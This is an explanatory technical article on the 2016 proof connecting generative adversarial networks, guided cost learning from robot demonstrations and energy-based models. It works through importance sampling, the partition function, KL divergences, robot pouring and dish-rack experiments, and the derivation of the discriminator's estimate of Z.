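# The equivalence between generative adversarial networks, guided cost learning and energy-based models

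## What are the three kinds of model that the result connects?

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can carry out the same computation as guided cost learning. A GAN is a system of two networks, a generator and a discriminator, that learns to produce realistic data. Guided cost learning is an algorithm that infers from demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The two are equivalent when the discriminator combines a learned cost with the generator's probability density. The equivalence extends to energy-based models, a broad family of probability models that includes this kind of inference from demonstrations as a special case.

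Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published the paper on 11 November 2016. It is theoretical and reports no new experiments. Following the proof requires some background from each of the three fields, which had developed separately and use different words for many of the same quantities.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train at the same time. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D receives an item x, which is either a generated sample or real training data, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who force each other to improve until the fakes look just like the real thing.

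Write p(x) for the probability density of the real data and q(x) for that of the generator's samples, with 𝔼_p and 𝔼_q for averages over each. The discriminator minimises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for a two-class classifier:

L(D) = 𝔼_p[−log D(x)] + 𝔼_q[−log(1 − D(x))]

The loss for each item is the negative logarithm of the probability that D gave to the correct label. If D outputs 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a real image and 2.30 for a generated one.

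To find the best possible discriminator, hold the generator fixed and let D take any value at each x independently. A single x then contributes the first line below to the loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives the second:

−p(x) log D − q(x) log(1 − D)

−p(x)/D + q(x)/(1 − D) = 0, so D⋆(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Where real data are three times as dense as generated samples, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.75. The formula rearranges to D⋆/(1 − D⋆) = p/q, so a well-trained discriminator's output gives the ratio of the two densities, even though it was never given either one. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, argues that using supervised learning to estimate this ratio is what sets GANs apart from other generative models. He also notes that in practice a discriminator can overfit or underfit the ratio, like any other classifier.

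The generator has two standard losses. The minimax loss, 𝔼_q[log(1 − D(x))], is the part of the discriminator's loss that depends on the generator, with its sign reversed. Against an optimal discriminator, lowering this loss lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q (a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are), and the minimum is at q = p, where D equals 1/2 everywhere. Early in training, however, the samples are poor and D is close to zero on them. If D outputs 0.01 for a sample, the slope of the minimax loss with respect to the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), has a size of only 0.01, so the generator learns almost nothing. The non-saturating loss, 𝔼_q[−log D(x)], has a slope of size 0.99 at the same point and leads to the same equilibrium. Finn and colleagues add the two losses, which gives the negative of the log-odds, with a slope of size one at every point.

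An ordinary GAN generator produces samples, but there is no practical way to compute the density q(x) of a given image. Goodfellow and colleagues list this among the disadvantages of their method. The 2016 result concerns generators whose density can be computed, such as autoregressive ones, which produce an item one element at a time with a known probability for each element. People using other generators accepted the missing density because GANs avoid two difficulties of energy-based models, normalising constants and slow sampling procedures.

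### Energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns a number E_θ(x), the energy, to every possible x, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. Low energy means high probability:

p_θ(x) = exp(−E_θ(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E_θ(x)) dx

Z is the partition function, the sum (for continuous data, the integral) of exp(−energy) over everything that could occur. Dividing exp(−energy) by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, if only three items are possible, A, B and C, with energies 0, 1 and 2, then exp(−energy) is 1, 0.368 and 0.135. Z is the sum of these values, 1.503, and the three probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

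Almost any network with a single output can serve as an energy function, whereas models with a computable likelihood must take a special form, such as a chain of conditional probabilities or an invertible transformation (Song and Kingma, 2021, *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*). The drawback is that Z is hard to compute. It took only two additions for three items, but a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible forms, or about 10²³⁶, and no computer can add up that many terms.

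Training usually means maximum likelihood: choosing θ so that the observed data become as probable as possible. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the data,

L(θ) = 𝔼_p[E_θ(x)] + log Z

and its gradient needs the derivative of log Z, which turns out to be an average over the model's own distribution (written 𝔼_pθ):

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(−E_θ(x)) (−∇E_θ(x)) dx = −𝔼_pθ[∇E_θ(x)]

∇L(θ) = 𝔼_p[∇E_θ(x)] − 𝔼_pθ[∇E_θ(x)]

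The gradient is the mean energy gradient on the data minus the mean energy gradient on samples from the model. Suppose that A, B and C occur in the data in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that each has its own adjustable energy. The gradient for A is 0.5 − 0.665 = −0.165, and for B and C it is +0.055 and +0.110. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the energy of A, which is too probable under the model, and lowers the energies of B and C. The energies stop changing when the model's proportions equal those of the data.

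So Z itself drops out of the gradient, but a demand for samples from p_θ takes its place. The traditional source is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which reaches a sample through a long series of small random moves. In the Langevin version, each move shifts x a little way downhill in energy and adds noise:

x ← x − (ε²/2) ∇ₓE_θ(x) + ε · noise

No step requires Z, because Z does not depend on x. However, the final x is guaranteed to follow p_θ only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Chains are slowest when the probable items lie in separate regions. If a ridge ten energy units high divides two valleys, the density on the ridge is about 22,000 times lower than on the valley floors, and a chain that starts on one side may stay there for a very long time. Goodfellow adds that there is no clear way to test whether a chain has converged, so practitioners often use its samples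 too early.

Sampling has to be repeated throughout training, since every change to θ changes the distribution to sample from. A common shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts the Markov chain at a data point and runs it for a small, fixed number of steps. This makes training practical, but Song and Kingma point out that cutting the chain short biases the gradient, and the resulting model may not capture the data faithfully. Other methods avoid Markov chains. Noise-contrastive estimation, for example, trains the model to distinguish data from samples of a known noise distribution. Another option, suggested in the GAN literature, is to train a second network to produce the samples in one pass.

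### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward (or its negative, a cost) and searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from observed behaviour. The data are trajectories, written τ, each a sequence of states and actions from one episode. One reason to infer the reward rather than copy the policy is that the reward can be used to predict what the agent would do in a changed environment.

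The inverse reinforcement learning problem has too many solutions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. To choose among the solutions, they used a heuristic, preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

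An observer can learn more about an agent's reward when the agent acts more randomly, but still can't determine it fully. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an agent that acts with some randomness because it maximises reward plus entropy, and an observer who knows its policy perfectly. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts about them, which leaves n numbers free. For any choice of long-run state values, some reward produces both those values and the observed behaviour. If the observer sees agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, the observer can determine the reward up to an additive constant.

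Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approached the ambiguity through probability. They describe each path by a list of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and require that the model's paths have the same average features as the demonstrated ones. Many distributions over paths satisfy this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which expresses no preference among paths beyond what the requirement forces. In terms of a cost, it is

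p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z

This is an energy-based model in which trajectories take the place of data points and the cost takes the place of the energy. Two paths of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a path 2.7 times less likely, so the model leaves room for demonstrators who make mistakes. The gradient carries over as well. Ziebart and colleagues found it to be a difference between the average features of the demonstrations and those of the model's paths, which is the two-average formula above for a cost that is linear in the features. (The equation as it stands suits deterministic environments. Where chance affects the next state, they multiply in the transition probabilities, as an approximation.)

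The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, so equally good paths are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from one place to another, two of which begin with the same turn. A model that splits probability evenly among the choices at each junction gives the route with its own first turn 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

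Their main test used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The fastest route shared 72.4%, and the route predicted by the best rival IRL method shared 77.7%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning a cost, and about one point came from the maximum-entropy form.

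The maximum-entropy model still leaves some ambiguity in the cost. Unlimited demonstrations would determine the cost of each complete trajectory up to a constant, because p_θ(τ) fixes the sum c_θ(τ) + log Z, but not how that cost is divided among the steps. For example, adding a toll of five for entering a bridge and a refund of five for leaving it changes the cost of two steps but not the total cost of a complete crossing.

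Z is again hard to compute. Ziebart and colleagues had a finite map, so they could compute the necessary averages with a recursion over it instead of listing every route. Finn and colleagues note that this works only in small, discrete domains and is impossible when the environment's dynamics (the rules for how it changes state) are unknown. For problems such as controlling a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics, Z has to be estimated from samples, which will come from a distribution other than p_θ.

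### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to compute an average over one distribution with samples from another. It multiplies each sample by a factor, the importance weight, that compensates for how often the sampler produces it. For the partition function, the weight is one over the sampler's probability:

Z = 𝔼_q[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ)]

Let A, B and C from the earlier example be trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2, and let the sampler produce A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

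| Trajectory | Cost | exp(−cost) | q | exp(−cost) / q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.25 | 1.47 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities in q, is 0.5 × 2.00 + 0.25 × 1.47 + 0.25 × 0.54 = 1.503, which is the correct Z. Any sampler that can produce every trajectory gives the right answer on average, but samplers differ greatly in how many samples they need. The ideal sampler is p_θ itself, because every row of the last column would then be 1.503 and a single sample would be enough.

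If a sampler chooses A only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C, the quotient for A becomes 100, while those for B and C are 0.74 and 0.27. A batch of ten samples has a 90% chance of missing A, and the estimate is then about 0.5. If A turns up once, the estimate jumps to about 10.5. The long-run average is still 1.503, but hardly any batch comes near it. Finn and colleagues identify this as the method's weakness, because the variance becomes very high when the sampler fails to cover some low-cost trajectories. A good estimate of Z therefore depends on a sampler close to p_θ, which guided cost learning obtains by training a policy on the current cost.

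### Forward and reverse KL divergence

"Close" can mean two things here. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is not symmetric:

KL(p‖q) = 𝔼_p[log(p(x)/q(x))]

KL(q‖p) = 𝔼_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

Both KL divergences are zero when the distributions p and q agree and positive otherwise. The forward version, KL(p‖q), averages over the data, so it becomes large when q gives little probability to places where data occur. The reverse version, KL(q‖p), averages over the sampler's output, so it becomes large when the sampler produces things that do not occur in the data.

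Forward and reverse KL lead to different fits when q is too simple to match p. Suppose p is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and +3, and q is a single normal distribution. Minimising forward KL gives a wide q, centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2, which covers both peaks but has 28 times the density of p at the midpoint, where data are rare. Minimising reverse KL gives a narrow q over either one of the peaks. The forward divergence is 0.46 for the wide fit and 8.31 for the narrow fit, while the reverse divergence is 0.94 for the wide fit and 0.69 for the narrow fit.

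The methods that the 2016 result connects use both directions of KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL from the data to the model, so fitting a cost or an energy this way pushes the model to cover the data. The sampler q is trained on the reverse KL from q to p_θ, which requires only samples from q and the current cost. At the optimal discriminator, the summed generator loss that Finn and colleagues use is also a reverse divergence, KL(q‖p).

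This pairing is risky because minimizing reverse KL can produce a sampler that ignores one of two peaks, which makes importance sampling inaccurate. Suppose p_θ is the two-peaked distribution, with Z equal to 1, and q covers only the right-hand peak. Almost every sample then has a quotient near 0.5, so the estimate of Z is about half its true value. The samples don't reveal the error, because their quotients are nearly all the same.

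GANs typically produce sharp images with little variety. Goodfellow once held a version of the view that the direction of the divergence explains this, but he now attributes the lack of variety to a defect in the training procedure. GANs that train on an approximation of forward KL still produce sharp samples from a small number of peaks. GANs also often settle on fewer peaks than their capacity allows, whereas reverse KL favours as many as the model can fit. The two-peaked example therefore shows what each divergence favours at its optimum, but it is a poor guide to what a particular GAN will do.

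### Matching terms

The terms used for the three kinds of model correspond closely, but the discriminator corresponds to the cost only in its structured form, D = p_θ/(p_θ + q), with the generator's known density filled in for q. An ordinary discriminator represents the ratio p/q, which shifts every time the generator changes. Once the generator matches the data, its output is 1/2 everywhere, so nobody can tell from it which items are probable and which are rare.

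| GAN | Maximum-entropy IRL | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Data point x | Trajectory τ | Data point x |
| Training data | Demonstrations | Training data |
| Structured discriminator | Cost c_θ (negative reward) | Energy E_θ |
| Trainable bias in the discriminator's last layer | log Z | log Z |
| Generator | Policy | Sampler |
| Discriminator update | Cost update | Maximum-likelihood step on the energy |
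| Generator update | Policy optimisation | Fitting the sampler to p_θ |

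## How does guided cost learning work?

Guided cost learning infers a cost from demonstrations and trains a policy on that cost at the same time. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, designed it for robots with unknown dynamics. Many earlier IRL algorithms repeatedly proposed a cost, solved a complete reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for it, compared that policy with the demonstrations and adjusted the cost. Solving even one of these reinforcement learning problems is very hard when the robot's dynamics are unknown. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost inside the policy optimization. The policy improves in small steps, and between steps the algorithm updates the cost using the trajectories the policy has just produced.

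### Earlier methods with a fixed sampler

Two earlier methods had estimated Z from samples without retraining the sampler. One, *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011), used a reward that is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. It took all its samples from one policy, which chose actions uniformly at random in the paper's racetrack experiment.

Relative entropy IRL requires no model of the environment. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its actions multiplied by the probability of the environment's responses to them. The second factor is the same for the model and the sampler, so it cancels in the importance weight, which then depends only on action probabilities that the experimenter knows.

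Relative entropy IRL needed only ten random trajectories on a 50-by-50 grid to recover a reward similar to the true one. A version of maximum-entropy IRL that first had to learn a model of the grid missed the reward for reaching the goal. In a harder task, tossing a ball on a string into a cup, the learned reward led to a 100% success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories. However, the features for that task included whether the ball was in the cup.

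Path integral IRL takes its samples from the neighbourhood of the demonstrations. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, developed it for robot arms, and Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, applied it to human reaching movements. The algorithm adds smooth random deviations to each demonstration τᵢ, always from the same normal distribution, which gives a set of variants τᵢₛ. It then looks for the cost that makes each demonstration cheap in comparison with its own variants:

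L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(−c_θ(τᵢ)) / Σₛ exp(−c_θ(τᵢₛ)) ]

This formula contains no importance weights. If the cost is linear in its features, the loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Mainprice and colleagues consider the fixed distribution an advantage because it builds in the expectation that movements are smooth, which reduces the number of samples the algorithm needs.

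The drawback is that the samples carry no information about trajectories far from the demonstrations. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) make this criticism in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*. Their method generates each new trajectory by solving a control problem under the current cost. It converged within six iterations on three simulated obstacle courses, where a path integral method failed to learn to avoid the obstacles. They attribute that failure to two conflicting features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

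Using the current cost to choose new samples is an older idea than guided cost learning. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, started with 50 trajectories around a single demonstration and in each round added the trajectory that was optimal under the current cost. They used no importance weights and described their simulation results as preliminary.

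### The algorithm

Guided cost learning combines an adaptive sampler with importance weights and a neural network for the cost. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a policy q, which is either random or fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record a few trajectories. In the simulated tests, Finn and colleagues recorded five per round.
3. Add these trajectories to a pool that holds the samples from all earlier rounds.
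4. Update the cost c_θ on the demonstrations and the weighted pool.
5. Update the policy so that its trajectories have a low cost under the new c_θ and high entropy.
6. Return to step 2.

The algorithm returns both the cost and the policy. It updates both using the same robot trajectories, which matters when every sample requires moving a physical arm.

### The cost update

The loss for the cost is the maximum-likelihood loss of an energy-based model, with the importance-sampling estimate in place of Z:

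L_cost(θ) = 𝔼_p[c_θ(τ)] + log 𝔼_q[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ)]

In practice both averages run over finite sets, N demonstrations τᵢ and M samples τⱼ. Write wⱼ = exp(−c_θ(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) for the weight of a sample. The gradient is then

∇L_cost = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇c_θ(τᵢ) − Σⱼ (wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ) ∇c_θ(τⱼ)

Each weight is divided by the sum of all the weights, so the second term is a weighted average over the samples. It approximates the average over p_θ in the exact gradient.

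In the earlier example, trajectories A, B and C have costs 0, 1 and 2 and appear in the demonstrations in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the policy produces the batch A, A, B, C, the weights are 2.00, 2.00, 1.47 and 0.54, or 0.333, 0.333, 0.245 and 0.090 after normalisation. The two copies of A have a combined weight of 0.665, which equals A's probability under the model. The gradient for A's cost is therefore 0.5 − 0.665 = −0.165, the same as in the exact calculation. This batch happens to match the policy's true proportions, but most small batches don't, and their gradients are noisier.

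The estimate of Z is right on average, but the loss uses its logarithm, and the average logarithm of a noisy quantity is lower than the logarithm of its average. The estimate of log Z is therefore too low on average, and this error shrinks as the batch grows.

The pool also contains trajectories from many past policies, each with a different density, so Finn and colleagues divide by the average density of all those policies. If an early policy gave some trajectory a density of 0.01 and a later one gave it 0.30, the average is 0.155 and the factor 1/q is 6.5. Using the early policy alone would make it 100. The weights in a region therefore stay moderate if at least one policy covers it well.

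### The policy update

The policy has its own loss, the expected cost minus the entropy:

L_sampler(q) = 𝔼_q[c_θ(τ)] + 𝔼_q[log q(τ)]

Minimising this loss is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the model. To see this, substitute log p_θ(τ) = −c_θ(τ) − log Z into the definition:

KL(q‖p_θ) = 𝔼_q[log q(τ)] − 𝔼_q[log p_θ(τ)]

= 𝔼_q[log q(τ)] + 𝔼_q[c_θ(τ)] + log Z

= L_sampler(q) + log Z

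The cost stays fixed while the policy trains, so log Z is constant and does not need to be computed. The policy's loss is lowest when q = p_θ, which is also the ideal distribution to sample from when estimating Z. If the learned cost is correct, p_θ is also the distribution of the demonstrations, so a policy that matched it exactly would imitate them perfectly.

In the three-trajectory example, a policy with proportions 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an expected cost of 0.75 and an entropy of 1.04, so its loss is −0.29. Adding log Z, which is 0.41, gives its divergence from the model, 0.12. A policy that always chooses A has the lowest possible expected cost, 0, but its entropy is also 0. Its loss is therefore 0, which is worse than −0.29, and its divergence is 0.41.

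For the robot experiments, Finn and colleagues used a policy in which each action is a linear function of the current state plus normally distributed noise, with separate coefficients for each of 100 time steps. The optimiser fits a linear approximation of the dynamics to the latest trajectories and computes the best controller for that approximation. It also limits how far the new trajectory distribution can move from the old one, because the approximation holds only near the trajectories it was fitted to. This limit also helps early in training, when the learned cost is still poor and optimising the policy too heavily against it would produce the wrong trajectories.

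This kind of policy produces a normal distribution over trajectories. Because that distribution has only one peak, it can miss one of two demonstrated ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

### Why the sample pool includes demonstrations

Finn and colleagues add demonstrations to the samples whenever they estimate Z from a small batch, because the loss can otherwise become unbounded. They report that this happened often in practice.

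For example, if a batch contains one demonstration, A, and two samples, B and C, the first term of the loss is the cost of A, while the estimate of log Z depends only on the costs of B and C. A flexible network can lower the cost of A by 100, which lowers the loss by 100, and it can keep doing this without limit. If A is also among the samples, exp(−c_θ(A)) appears inside the logarithm, so lowering the cost of A by 100 raises the estimate of log Z by about 100, which cancels the gain.

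Finn and colleagues give another reason in the later equivalence paper: demonstrations cover low-cost trajectories that the policy misses. They write μ for an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and p̃ for an estimate of the density of the demonstrations:

L_cost(θ) = 𝔼_p[c_θ(τ)] + log 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / (½p̃(τ) + ½q(τ))]

The mixture greatly helps when the sampler chooses A only 1% of the time. Half of the draws now come from the demonstrations, where A makes up 50%, so the density of A in the mixture is 0.255 and its quotient falls from 100 to 3.9. Only about one in twenty batches of ten draws now misses A.

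The formula requires the density p̃, but the true density of a human demonstrator's movements is unknown. Guided cost learning estimates it by fitting a single normal distribution to the demonstrated trajectories. Using the current model p_θ as the estimate instead leads to the GAN form of the algorithm.

### The consistency test

Finn and colleagues tested whether the algorithm recovers a known distribution of trajectories. They generated 40 demonstrations of a simulated point mass moving to the origin, drawn from four normal distributions with different starting positions. They then measured the KL divergence between the learned policy's trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps.

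The divergence was 230.66 when the weights used the true density of the demonstrations and 272.71, about 18% higher, when they used the fitted normal distribution. Finn and colleagues conclude that the approximation does very little harm in this setting. However, the true demonstrations also came from normal distributions, which favours the approximation. Human demonstrations that follow several strategies would fit a normal distribution less well.

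Finn and colleagues also call the first result very close to the true distribution, but that claim is harder to judge. The result is a divergence of 2.3 per time step. Two one-dimensional normal distributions of equal width have that divergence when their means are 2.1 standard deviations apart, although each time step here involves several dimensions.

Without the entropy term, the policy found roughly the right mean but had zero variance. This is expected, because the policy then minimizes its loss by always repeating the lowest-cost trajectory.

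Without importance weights, the mean was again about right, but the variance was much too large. If the weights are missing, the cost loss is lowest when q(τ) exp(−c_θ(τ)), rather than exp(−c_θ(τ)) alone, is proportional to p(τ). If the policy also matches its own target, q is proportional to exp(−c_θ), so q² is proportional to p and q is proportional to the square root of p. For a normal distribution, this leaves the mean unchanged and doubles the variance. In the three-trajectory example, demonstrations in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would lead to a policy with proportions 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. This calculation assumes a pool of current samples only, so the variance need not exactly double in the experiment, but the error is in the direction that Finn and colleagues observed.

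### Simulated and real robots

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL on three simulated tasks, which were steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. They extended both older methods to neural network costs, so the comparison tests the sampling more than the form of the cost. Guided cost learning could generally learn more complex tasks. Extra samples mostly did not help the older methods, because they all came from the same distribution.

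The neural network costs had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and the likelihood alone did not constrain them enough. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to the loss, one on abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory and another on demonstrations whose cost does not fall steadily towards the goal. When they removed the first penalty, the peg no longer went into the hole. The equivalence proof covers the loss without these penalties, so it does not fully describe the system that produced the robot results.

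The real-robot tests used a PR2, a research robot with seven-joint arms. People demonstrated two tasks by moving its arm by hand. In the first, the robot had to place a plate gently into a given slot of a dish rack, and a trial succeeded if the plate was in the right slot and unbroken. Finn and colleagues had tried to write a cost function for this task themselves, and the resulting motion cracked a plate. In the second, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, locating the target cup through features learned from camera images. The success rate for this task is the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup.

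Guided cost learning produces a cost and a policy, and the last two columns of the table evaluate them separately. The policy column gives the result for the policy trained alongside the cost. For the final column, Finn and colleagues kept the learned cost and optimised a new policy on it.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy | Guided cost learning: cost reoptimised |
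|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not given |

Guided cost learning's advantage over relative entropy IRL did not come from using more samples to learn the cost. It used 90 samples for the dish task, compared with 100 for relative entropy IRL. For two positions of the target cup, it used 75 and 130 samples, while relative entropy IRL used 150 for each.

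The older method doesn't train a policy alongside the cost, so its score comes from a policy optimised on the finished cost. The fair comparison in the pouring task is therefore between policies optimised on each method's finished cost. Guided cost learning scored 34% on this measure, or about five almonds, and the older method scored 10%, or one or two. The policy that guided cost learning trained alongside its cost poured nearly thirteen almonds.

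The gap between 84.7% and 34% shows that a policy can perform a task well even though the cost it trained on is a poor guide by itself. Finn and colleagues describe the learned cost as local, because the loss adjusts it only on trajectories that the demonstrators or the policy produced. Training doesn't correct the network's output elsewhere, so a new policy that starts from scratch may find a movement there that has a low cost but spills the almonds. The original policy avoided this because the cost was updated as the policy trained. If the policy drifted towards a movement whose cost was wrongly low, that movement entered the pool and the next update raised its cost.

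Finn and colleagues also suggest that training on a new cup position provides information about how the task varies, since the demonstrations cover only a small part of that variation. For the hardest tasks, they found that rerunning the whole algorithm for each new position usually worked better than reusing the cost, and they advise keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

Following that advice means giving up one of the main reasons for inferring a cost, which is to predict or produce good behaviour in a changed environment. A learned cost can sometimes transfer, as in the dish task, where new policies succeeded with it at different positions in the rack. In the pouring task, guided cost learning was much better at imitating the demonstrators than at recovering what they were trying to achieve.

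## What does the 2016 result prove?

Finn and colleagues proved that a GAN with a structured discriminator makes the same updates as guided cost learning. Training the discriminator updates the cost exactly as guided cost learning does, and training the generator is the same as training the policy. The proof begins by showing that the discriminator learns an estimate of the partition function Z, because the cost update depends on that estimate.

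The proof covers the version of guided cost learning that estimates the demonstrations' density with the current model p_θ. The closely related algorithm that Finn and colleagues ran on robots used a normal distribution fitted to the demonstrations instead.

### Building the structured discriminator

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs D⋆ = p/(p + q). An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio from examples. If the generator's density is available, however, only p is unknown. Finn and colleagues therefore fill in q and let the network estimate p, using the maximum-entropy model as the form of the estimate:

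D_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + q(τ)), where p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z

Here Z is a trainable number that the optimiser adjusts along with θ. Nobody computes the sum over all trajectories, and the definition does not require Z to equal that sum.

The structured discriminator is very close to a normal classifier. Most two-class networks end with a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns any number u into a probability. The input u is the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)). For the structured discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals p_θ/q, so

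log(D_θ/(1 − D_θ)) = log p_θ − log q = −c_θ − log Z − log q

D_θ(τ) = σ(−c_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ))

A normal classifier already has the first two terms, a network output (−c_θ) and a trainable bias (−log Z). The only change is to subtract log q(τ) from the input to the sigmoid. If the policy gave a trajectory a density of 0.01, the subtraction would add 4.6 to the log-odds, because a trajectory that the policy rarely produces is more likely to be a demonstration. In a deterministic environment, log q(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the policy's actions, which are easy to record as the policy runs.

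The subtraction also reduces what the network has to learn. An ordinary discriminator must learn both log p and log q, while the structured one receives log q and only has to learn log p.

Other models of p can replace exp(−c_θ)/Z. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) describes a way to improve image generators. The method builds the discriminator from the likelihoods under the model being trained and under a frozen copy, which supplies the fake samples. Both likelihoods are already normalised, so the discriminator doesn't need Z. With unlimited capacity, the model that minimises the discriminator's loss equals the data distribution.

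### An example with two outcomes

A case with two possible outcomes is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the first outcome makes up 80% of the data and the second 20%, so p = (0.8, 0.2), while the generator produces each half the time, so q = (0.5, 0.5). The first outcome has a cost of 0 and the second a cost of θ.

The first outcome is four times as common in the data, so the correct θ is log 4, or about 1.386, which makes exp(−θ) equal to 1/4. Training starts at θ = 0, where the model assigns the outcomes equal probability.

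The data determine only the sum c_θ + log Z, so the first cost can be fixed at 0 without loss of generality. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) merge the two terms into one learned function, f_θ = −c_θ − log Z, and call the method GAN-GCL. They note that the optimal f_θ gives the reward up to a constant.

### The discriminator's estimate of Z

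As before, μ is an equal mixture of the demonstrations and the policy's samples. Its true density is ½p + ½q, but p is unknown, so write μ̃ for the estimate that uses the model instead:

μ̃(τ) = ½p_θ(τ) + ½q(τ)

The denominator of the discriminator is 2μ̃, which means that D_θ = p_θ/(2μ̃) and 1 − D_θ = q/(2μ̃). Substituting both into the cross-entropy loss gives

L(D_θ) = 𝔼_p[−log D_θ] + 𝔼_q[−log(1 − D_θ)]

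= 𝔼_p[c_θ] + log Z − 𝔼_q[log q] + 2𝔼_μ[log μ̃] + 2 log 2

The first two terms come from −log p_θ. The denominator contributes the average of log μ̃ over the data and its average over the samples, which add up to twice its average over the mixture. The published derivation leaves out the constant 2 log 2, which does not affect the derivatives.

Z occurs in two places, the term log Z and the p_θ inside μ̃. The derivative of log Z is 1/Z, and the derivative of μ̃ is −½exp(−c_θ)/Z². At the minimum, the two contributions cancel:

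1/Z − 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ) / (Z² μ̃)] = 0

Multiplying by Z² and rearranging gives

Z = 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

This is guided cost learning's importance-sampling formula for the partition function, with p_θ as the estimate of the demonstrations' density. Training the classifier in the usual way therefore makes its bias converge to an estimate of −log Z. The solution is a minimum because the loss is convex in log Z, just as the logistic regression loss is convex in the intercept.

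In the two-outcome example at θ = 0, exp(−cost) is 1 for both outcomes. If Z is 2, then p_θ and μ̃ are both (0.5, 0.5), while the mixture's true proportions are (0.65, 0.35). The right-hand side of the equation is 0.65/0.5 + 0.35/0.5 = 2, so Z = 2 satisfies it. The discriminator's loss is 1.386 when Z is 2 and rises to 1.504 when Z is either 1 or 4.

The condition requires the discriminator's average output over the mixture to be exactly 1/2, because p_θ/μ̃ is 2D_θ. Half of the items in the mixture are real, so a classifier with a well-adjusted bias should output 1/2 on average. If Z is too small, p_θ is too large everywhere and the average output is too high.

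Z appears on both sides of the formula because μ̃ contains it. One way to solve for Z is to substitute repeatedly. Starting from Z = 1, the right-hand side gives 1.33, then 1.60, 1.78 and 1.88, approaching 2. A GAN instead reaches the solution by gradient descent on the bias.

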